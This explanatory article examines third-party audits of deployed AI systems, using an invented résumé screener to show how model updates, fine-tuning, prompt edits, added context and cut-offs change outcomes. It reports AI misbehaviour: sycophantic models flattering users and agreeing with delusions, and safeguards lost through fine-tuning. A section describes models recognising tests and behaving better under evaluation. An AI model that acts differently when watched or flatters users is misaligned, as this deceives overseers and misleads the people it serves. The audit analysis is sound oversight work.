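# Third-Party Auditing of Deployed AI Systems

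## What an audit of a deployed AI system is

In a third-party audit of a deployed AI system, an outside body assesses and reports how far the system meets stated criteria. "Deployed" means that an organisation already uses the system on people. The outside body is independent of both that organisation and the company that built the system. Audits usually cover systems that help make consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care, insurance, education or public benefits. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's public guide to the European Union's AI Act, gives the examples of systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain medical treatment, a certain job or a loan to buy an apartment.

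People use the word "audit" interchangeably with "impact assessment", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberately provoking a system into failing), according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington. Anyone who writes an audit requirement has to define the term, because a company may otherwise submit the least rigorous assessment that can be called an audit.

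### From the model to the applicant

This example uses an invented résumé screener. A large AI company trains a general-purpose language model, a program that reads and writes text, and rents out access to it over the internet. A software vendor builds the screener around that model. The vendor's parser turns each résumé into plain text. A system prompt, standing instructions that applicants never see, directs the model to score the text from 0 to 100 against the job description. A warehouse company buys the screener, writes the job description and sets a cut-off of 70. Its recruiters read the applications above the cut-off and rarely open the rest. An applicant who scored 66 gets a rejection by email.

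The model here is the language model, and the AI system is the model plus everything around it, including the parser and the recruiters' habit of ignoring low scores. The AI company and the vendor are both developers ("providers" in European law) because each builds something and supplies it to others. The warehouse company is the deployer.

Control over the screener is split among the parties in this chain. The AI company decides how to train the model and when to replace it, but never learns who got the job. The vendor can rewrite the prompt and the parser, but it cannot look inside the rented model and depends on the AI company for access to it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, a financial start-up in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. The disruption affected more than 60 accounts, and Belo's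 only recourse was a Google Form.

The employer picks the vendor and the cut-off score, and keeps the record of which applicants advanced. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), it is also legally liable for discrimination, often while relying on a high-level summary from the vendor. Applicants can complain or contest the decision, but they don't know the scoring method and may not know that software scored them. Regulators can impose penalties, but they mostly work from documents and audit reports rather than examining the system itself.

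Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude, from a literature review and a reading of three laws, that no single party could audit the assembled system even if all the parties cooperated. That conclusion looks too strong for the question of whether the screener rejects one group more often than another. An auditor can compare rejection rates using the employer's records of applications and outcomes, along with some record of applicants' sex or race. Finding the cause of a gap is much harder, because a parser, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off can each look unbiased alone and still discriminate in combination, and each company sees only its own part of the pipeline.

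### Why a test of the model is not a test of the system

A screener's results can depend heavily on the cut-off score, which the model's developer never touches. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the warehouse company. With a cut-off of 50, 900 men and 880 women pass. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, is 0.88 / 0.90, or about 0.98. If the employer raises the cut-off to 80 and the model, the prompt and the résumés stay the same, 200 men and 120 women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.60. A gap of about three points between the average scores of men and women, with the women's scores slightly more bunched together, is enough to produce both results. The vendor could test a range of cut-offs before selling the screener, but only the employer knows which one is in use and who applied.

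European law makes the same distinction between model and system. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that become AI systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, laws such as the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers different duties.

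Measurement has focused on the model rather than the full system. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent targeted the full system. They reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model and found confusion between the two even there. For instance, one team set out to audit systems that classify melanomas but measured only model-level quantities such as sensitivity, the share of true cancers that the model catches.

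### Who does the checking

Auditors classify audits by who conducts them. Under the current edition of ISO's standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself or has someone conduct it on its behalf. Somebody with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, conducts a second-party audit. Independent auditing organisations or government agencies conduct third-party audits, which ISO says include certification and statutory audits.

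If the vendor's own data scientists test the screener, they are doing a first-party check. If the warehouse company tests it before signing the contract, the check is second-party, even if the company hires consultants to run it. The company did not build the screener, but it sets the cut-off and answers for the rejections, so when it tests how the whole system treats applicants, it is examining its own conduct. A third-party auditor must therefore be independent of both the developer and the deployer.

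Staff carrying out internal checks can reach code and training data that outsiders rarely see, and they can fix a fault before it harms anyone. The weakness of internal checks is credibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the results of internal audits rarely reach people outside the company.

Independence also comes in degrees that ISO's labels don't show. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, ranks four kinds of review from least to most independent: self-review, review by another team in the same organisation, review by a separate firm that the audited company hires and pays, and review by a third party such as a regulator or an insurer. Bogen's practical test, which works at any of these levels, is whether the audited company controls which systems the auditor examines, what questions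 the auditor may ask and what becomes public.

### What sets an audit apart from other checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises AI models, AI systems or the organisations that operate them. It uses "audit" only for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Running 5,000 test résumés through an AI screener and recording the scores is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent party compares the scores with a criterion and signs a conclusion. A pre-release evaluation is the same kind of measurement, made before users have access to the model.

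An impact assessment covers consequences more broadly, and the organisation that builds or uses the system usually writes it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that Congress has not passed, would have required companies to compare an automated system with the decision process it replaced, document its likely harms and benefits after consulting affected communities, and keep testing its performance across groups. The warehouse company could do all of this conscientiously without an outsider examining the screener.

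A certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation conforms to a standard, and an audit is often the work that precedes it. The European Union's procedure for products is the conformity assessment, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The definition does not specify who carries out this process, so a provider may complete it alone, and a completed assessment does not prove that a third party was involved. Outside assessors are called "conformity assessment bodies", and become "notified bodies" once a national authority has designated them.

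Brundage and colleagues use "continuous monitoring" to mean ongoing observation that aims to catch changes that might invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions. A weekly chart of pass rates by sex would do this for the screener. The employer would see a sudden drop among women, but somebody would still have to judge whether the drop breaks a rule.

### The four parts of an audit

An audit needs criteria, evidence, an independent judgement, and a report to someone who can act on it. This list condenses two established ones. ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the criteria. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements of an assurance engagement: three separate parties, a suitable subject, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written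 report. Neither list requires the report's reader to be able to act on it. This omission does little harm when a company commissions an audit of itself, because the company can act on the findings. But applicants rejected by an AI screener may never see the report, and could not change the screener if they did.

Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. "The screener must be fair" is too vague to be a criterion. "In each job category, over twelve months of real applications, the impact ratio must not fall below 0.8" is specific enough, whether or not it is a good standard of fairness. Bogen recommends that evaluators fix the acceptable range before they run the test. Weak criteria encourage what legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu named "audit-washing", the use of an easy audit to misrepresent a system's performance or risks. *AI System Evaluations*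 (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports that public commenters raised this concern. NTIA says that, at the very least, an audit should be capable of validating claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls that govern it.

Audit evidence has to be verifiable, and it usually comes from samples because an audit has a deadline and a budget. It also has to come from the level at which a fault occurs. Davis and colleagues explain that in aerospace, a fault that arises in the assembled system calls for a test of the assembled system. An audit of the screener would therefore examine real applications at the employer's actual cut-off and what the recruiters did next, none of which the vendor's demonstration data can show. How much of this evidence an auditor can obtain depends on access, which varies widely.

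An audit needs someone who is responsible for the judgement and can refuse to give a clean result. *Who Audits Whom* would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest hypotheses, but it leaves the opinion to a named human with the authority to withhold it. Much of the literature is vague about who makes the judgement. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, only 44.8 percent used the term "auditor", most often without indicating the auditor's position or qualifications. In 46.6 percent, developers of the audited system took part in the audit. Developers often have to take part because they hold the data and the code, but their participation becomes a problem when nobody else is responsible for the conclusion.

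The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, gives a concrete model for an audit report. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and, unless it is "positive", suggest improvements and a timeframe for making them. To have any effect, a report on the screener must reach the vendor, who can rewrite the prompt, the employer, who can move the cut-off, or a regulator, who may be able to order either change.

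### Two places to regulate

Governments can set rules for the developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can also require audits of AI systems already in use.

| | Rules for frontier developers | Audits of systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | The frontier model and its developer's safety and security practices | The whole AI system, as a particular deployer runs it |
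| Timing | Mainly before release; some proposals continue through deployment | After the system has begun to affect people, and again at intervals or after changes |
| Party bound | The model's developer | The deployer, the vendor or both |
| Harm in view | Misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI | Wrong or discriminatory decisions about jobs, loans, medical care and the like |

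Either lever can involve outside auditors. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have required developers to assess models above a certain computing power or training cost for "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Third-party auditors would have checked the developers' compliance. The harms listed in the table's first column come from Brundage and colleagues, who want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole company and to continue after release. Their proposal excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models, but they say that managing the risks will probably also require deployment-level assessments in particular high-risk settings.

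The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models and separate duties for high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

A law like SB 1047 would have made the AI company behind the invented screener accountable for catastrophic misuse of its model, and it would have placed no duties on the warehouse company. An audit rule for hiring systems would instead require an audit of the warehouse company's cut-off of 70, and the AI company might never learn of it.

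## How a system changes after it has been evaluated

Suppose an independent tester examined the résumé screener in January, before the warehouse company bought it, and found that men and women passed at nearly equal rates. In June the product name and contract are the same, but the AI company has replaced the language model, the vendor has reworded the system prompt, and the warehouse company has raised its cut-off and begun hiring in another town. Any of these changes can affect who gets an interview, and no single company knows about all of them.

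### The supplier updates the model

The vendor's software sends each résumé to the AI company's servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and names the model that should process it. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version that usually has a date in its name. Others are aliases, which the AI company can switch to a newer version at any time. If the vendor uses an alias, a different model may start scoring résumés even though nobody at the vendor has changed the software. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that with ordinary software components, engineers choose when to adopt a new version and can test it first.

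Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early measurement in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version scored about half because it answered "not prime" almost every time. It had also stopped writing out the intermediate steps that the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request for steps, the March version had scored only 59.6 percent, so much of the drop came from the prompt no longer working in June. The older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

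Random variation can't explain shifts of this size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues put the same question to the same version twice, the answers disagreed only 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. But both GPT-4 versions carried public dates, so the 2023 study measured how much an update can change a model's answers and did not detect an undisclosed update.

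*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour had reversed within two months while its API name stayed the same. In early October 2025, the researchers had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and recorded ChatGPT-5's responses over 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. An earlier project, Spiral-Bench, had used the same scenarios and API name in mid-August. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and agreement with delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. By October, the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar margin. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in testing method is an unlikely explanation, although 14 conversations is a small sample.

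Updates can also fix faults, so an old test result may make a system look worse than it now is. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice during the research, and the last version attempted such persuasion about 50 percentage points less often in some categories, including physical violence.

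*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how common undisclosed changes are. The study sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider). It recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words, and flagged a change when those probabilities moved far outside their usual fluctuation. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. So a vendor renting an open model from a hosting company seems to have run a larger risk of undisclosed changes than one renting from OpenAI. The method cannot distinguish new hardware from a retrained model, so nobody knows how many of the 37 would have altered a decision about a person.

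The supplier may not know what an update has changed either. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks missed this. Results from its standard behavioural tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not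 announce it, so businesses that relied on ChatGPT that week were not alerted to test it again.

Outsiders currently have no way to confirm that the model they are using is the one described in the developer's safety report. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers. All nine offered versioned names, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the evaluated version was the one running. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Such a check seems technically feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the deployed files, which lets a tester confirm later that the files have not changed.

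Changing the model behind a hiring screener matters if the new model picks different people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. The two applicants in each pair differed only in having a typically Black or a typically White name, and the model answered yes or no to interviewing each one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant difference. The study is good evidence that a vendor who moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have reversed the gap, but it is weak evidence about 2023 models in general because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one tested.

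### Somebody fine-tunes the model

A vendor might collect several thousand past hiring decisions and train a rented model on them until its scores resemble the recruiters' choices. This training adjusts the same internal numbers that the model uses for every other task, so it can also change how the model behaves in situations the examples don't cover.

Safety researchers first noticed this with refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues reported that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the loss as partial and adds that people can also train safeguards away on purpose. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in three models that process sound, across four harmless datasets and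 two safety tests. The models complied with a single-digit percentage of harmful requests before fine-tuning and as many as 87 percent afterwards. They could still detect that a request was harmful but no longer refused it. The researchers had filtered the training data, so 87 percent is probably closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical customer's data.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the flawed code mattered as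 well as the flaws.

More training may not fully undo the damage from harmful fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on a harmful set of images and then trained again on harmless data. In one example, a language model acting as judge gave the model's answer a misalignment score of 95 before the second round of training and 55 after it. The later answer was still judgemental and stereotyped. This is only one example, but it is a reason to test a repaired model before relying on it.

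Lenders and employers need a model to do much more than refuse dangerous requests. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model assessed every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's data and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by 12.0 percentage points on average. The gap was 8.8 points for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model fine-tuned for finance.

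The finance model looks fairer than the general model on denials alone, but worse in its stated reasons. Agarwal and colleagues divided the applications into 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. In eight of these, insufficient cash appeared significantly more often in the finance model's reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, while the general model showed no such difference in any combination. In seven, credit history appeared more often in the finance model's reasons, although the applications contained no credit history. The two models may differ in more than their financial training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But it shows that a re-test limited to approval rates could find an improvement and miss a new problem in the stated reasons.

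### The vendor rewrites the prompt

Changing a system prompt means editing a text file. The new wording applies from the next request, and the model's version number stays the same. On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery, a day before it began restoring the older model. The same speed makes mistakes and sabotage easy. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

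A short instruction can greatly change a model's credit recommendations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo real mortgage applications, to which they had added a race and a credit score. The model recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling it to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the racial gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

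Agarwal and colleagues tried the same kind of remedy and got mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut its denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending compliance examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, to obey anti-discrimination law widened its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. With that reminder, 68.1 percent of Qwen's denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois listed the uninformative reason "Other", compared with 41.7 percent for the matched White neighbourhoods.

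Several things could explain the disagreement. Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race when they tested the instruction, so the model had an obvious item to disregard, whereas a neighbourhood's make-up is a more indirect signal. Agarwal and colleagues used small models and didn't use the message format each model was trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Their results therefore don't prove that anti-bias prompts fail in commercial lending. But an instruction that removed a gap in one model may not do so in the next, so anyone who edits the instruction or replaces the model has to measure the gap again.

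### New documents and tools reach the model

A model's input usually includes more than the vendor's prompt. With every request, a screener may also send the job description, a page about the company or notes from earlier interviews. If someone in marketing rewrites the company page, the input for every applicant changes, and that person may not know that the screener uses the page.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how company details in a prompt affect a model's hiring decisions. They took real résumés from the information technology sector, varied the names to signal race and gender, and told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. When they added a company name, a location and a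 description of company culture from Meta's public careers page, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so by 6 to 9. In the three commercial models, the gap stayed about as large after the page's language about diversity was removed, so proofreading the page for risky phrases would not have revealed the cause.

Tools have a similar effect because they bring in information that the tester never supplied. A screener with a search tool might find an applicant's social media profile, and one with memory might be influenced by earlier applicants. There are few published measurements of this. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general increase.

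The filters, instructions and other layers around a model can together have a large effect on how it behaves. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat app with the API version that OpenAI provides for studying the app's behaviour. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The researchers could not see which layers were responsible. Most automated tests go through the API, so they may misjudge a product that people use through an app.

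### The deployer moves the threshold

The warehouse company widened the gap in pass rates when it raised its cut-off from 50 to 80, but no applicant's score changed. An auditor who has saved the scores can therefore calculate pass rates at any cut-off without running the model again.

Some systems give no score, and the deployer sets the standard in words. Karvonen and Marks found that this kind of threshold can change how a model judges each applicant. When they asked the commercial models to write out their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap that the Meta page had caused disappeared. When they also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent, the gap came back. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under this instruction, so the researchers had to use an older Claude model instead. The same instruction can therefore set very different standards in different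 models, and an auditor has to rerun the applications whenever the deployer changes it.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and GPT-4o to review the written reasoning in cases where outcomes were biased, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found none in the reasoning for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed.

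### Different people use the system

A fairness result is an average over the people in the test, so it can change when the mix of applicants changes, even if the system treats each type of applicant exactly as before. Bowen and colleagues found an approval gap between Black and white applicants of 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. A lender might test such a model on applicants with average scores and then buy a business that serves people with poor credit. If half of its applicants now have low scores, the overall gap rises from 8.5 to about 10.9 points with the same model, prompt and threshold.

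Location can matter as much as creditworthiness. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's gap averaged 12.0 points but was 20.6 points for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. A lender expanding there would underestimate the problem if it relied on the average. The best-known case in medicine is the sepsis model made by the health-software company Epic, which the section on medical triage examines.

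### The model recognises the test

A pre-release result can also mislead even if the system has not changed, because a model that detects signs of testing might avoid misconduct that it would commit in ordinary use.

A clean result may be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misconduct, but the model suspected a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to behaviour, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misconduct in such scenarios is below about 0.3 percent. If suspicion makes the model behave better, only the other 40 scenarios are evidence about ordinary use, and the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent. The truth may lie anywhere between these cases, since a model can raise the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway.

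A model that screens résumés might also recognise a test if it received a batch of near-identical applications with different names. Real applications from last month would give it no such clue. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, along with monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents.

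### What survives these changes, and how long an audit lasts

Pre-release testing is still useful to a deployer, because some properties of a model persist in the systems built around it. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, every gap that the added context produced favoured Black and female candidates, whichever model or company the researchers used. They also used artificial prompts to locate the internal patterns that correspond to race and gender in four open-weight models. Neutralising those patterns while the models ran kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every realistic setting they tried, including one where only a college affiliation hinted at race, so what they measured inside the model in one setting remained useful in others. A vendor that rents its model could not do this alone, because it requires access to the model's internals.

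Bowen and colleagues likewise saw similar racial gaps in mortgage recommendations from eight models by three developers. But a pattern found across models may not hold for other tasks. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest such gap among their 14 models. The same model denied mortgages more often to applicants from minority neighbourhoods in all 15 of Agarwal and colleagues' combinations. The two studies used different signals of race, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer's statement that a model "favours" or "disfavours" a group means little unless the developer also names the task.

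A model that treats groups equally in a test may also contain biases that a later change brings out. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model that treated mortgage applicants with typically Black and typically White names equally, and concluded that it still contained racial associations that could influence decisions.

The fine-tuning results suggest that if a model showed a dangerous ability in pre-release testing, a deployer should assume it still has that ability after release. A refusal to do something dangerous, however, may not survive the next round of training. Findings about fairness are even more fragile, since a careers page or a sentence in the prompt can change them.

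An audit of a system in use avoids some of these problems because the auditor sees the actual prompt, cut-off and applicants, but it then starts to go out of date in the same ways. For example, an auditor might have reported that a screener built on GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names. If the vendor had switched to GPT-4o-mini the next month, the report would have been wrong about which group was at a disadvantage. An audit report should therefore record the model version, the system prompt, the documents and tools, the cut-off, and the dates and make-up of the applicant pool, so that readers can work out which findings a given change puts in doubt. A later section covers whether the law requires a new check.

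The model version is the hardest item on that list to verify, given what Abraham and Bucknall found. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly test would help, and it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But it only works where the provider discloses word probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23 percent of the reachable endpoints did. The test would also miss a higher cut-off or a new group of applicants, since these don't change the model and show up only in the employer's own records.

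## Whether to regulate the model or its use

Legislators who can't regulate everything at once have to choose whether to start with the AI company behind a product, such as a résumé screener, or with the company that uses it, such as a warehouse operator. The two choices protect against largely different harms.

### The case for starting with the use

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known argument for considering how a model is used when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on the cost and computing power of their training.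 Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

Of Newsom's complaints, only the one about settings is an argument for regulating use. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature could look for a better measure of danger than computing power and still place the duties on developers. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, although this definition would also exclude a small model that specialised in biology. Newsom agreed with the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that California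 could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reported that Wiener still called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in overseeing massive corporations.

Newsom's point about thresholds is strongest for systems that make decisions about people. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied more mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 7 × 10²³ operations. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois start at 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which is more than a hundred times higher.

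Even a lower threshold would leave out many of these systems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so it excludes a statistical formula that scores loan applicants, whatever its size. The Act also deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A biased screener could reject a million people without meeting that definition.

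Even when a model is large enough for these laws to cover it, the harm may come from the setting in which it is used, as it did when Karvonen and Marks added a careers page to a hiring prompt. No developer can test every page a customer might add. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists predicting how people will use a system in different settings as an unsolved problem for outside assessment. An audit at the point of use avoids much of that guesswork because the setting already exists.

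The employer's records also contain the evidence of any disparity, but one employer may have too few applicants for it to be detectable. Suppose a screener passes 40 percent of men and 32 percent of women, and an employer receives 50 applications from each group. The true gap is 8 points, but the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the measured gap, is almost 10. If 100 such employers pooled their records, the standard error would fall to about 1 point and the gap would be clear. The vendor or a regulator could do the pooling, so deployers' control of the outcome data is a good reason to require them to keep records but a weaker reason to leave all of the analysis to them.

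Finally, discrimination law already applies to employers and lenders, whether or not they use software. An auditor of a hiring system can take a criterion from rules that courts have applied for decades, while an auditor of a frontier developer has to work with standards that Brundage and colleagues call nascent. Even the leading federal bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would preserve states' power to regulate deployers through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law. But a law doesn't ensure that anyone checks compliance, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored the application is unlikely to sue.

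### The argument from "normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against concentrating on the most powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the main approach to catastrophic risk should be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They believe that drastic interventions justified by the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI would make matters much worse. Their follow-up essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience relies on many separate defences. For example, a hospital that patches its software quickly is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

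This is weaker support for auditing deployers than it first appears. Narayanan's slide deck, which shares the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, summarizes the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Diffusion means adoption, and requiring every hospital and employer to pay for an audit could slow it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes. So the essays leave open whether a lender should have to submit its scoring system to an auditor.

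Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also compatible with auditing developers. An annual audit is much milder than nonproliferation, and they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Published audits of frontier companies would serve that goal.

The choice depends mainly on how quickly AI's effects arrive. Narayanan expects its transformative effects to unfold over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt at the point of use. He and Kapoor present this as their median forecast and don't assign probabilities to other outcomes. Protection against catastrophe matters mostly in the less likely outcomes, so a median forecast can't settle whether to have it. Their objection to chokepoints doesn't depend on the forecast, but resilience takes time and money to build. In the follow-up, they acknowledge that governments that fail to invest in resilience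 may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

### The case for starting with the developer

An audit of how a model is used can come too late to prevent serious harm. If a model gave somebody expert help with a biological weapon, an audit the following year could at best explain the deaths. Brundage and colleagues point out that safety rules have often followed disasters. The United States made approval mandatory for new drugs only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also give evidence that earlier checks can work. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, and developers then corrected them.

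A frontier model can also do damage without an outside deployer. Developers use their own models for research and may give internal versions wider permissions than the public product has. Thieves may copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research secrets from at least two frontier companies. They warn that an auditor who looked only at the flagship product could correctly report that it was well controlled and miss a riskier internal model.

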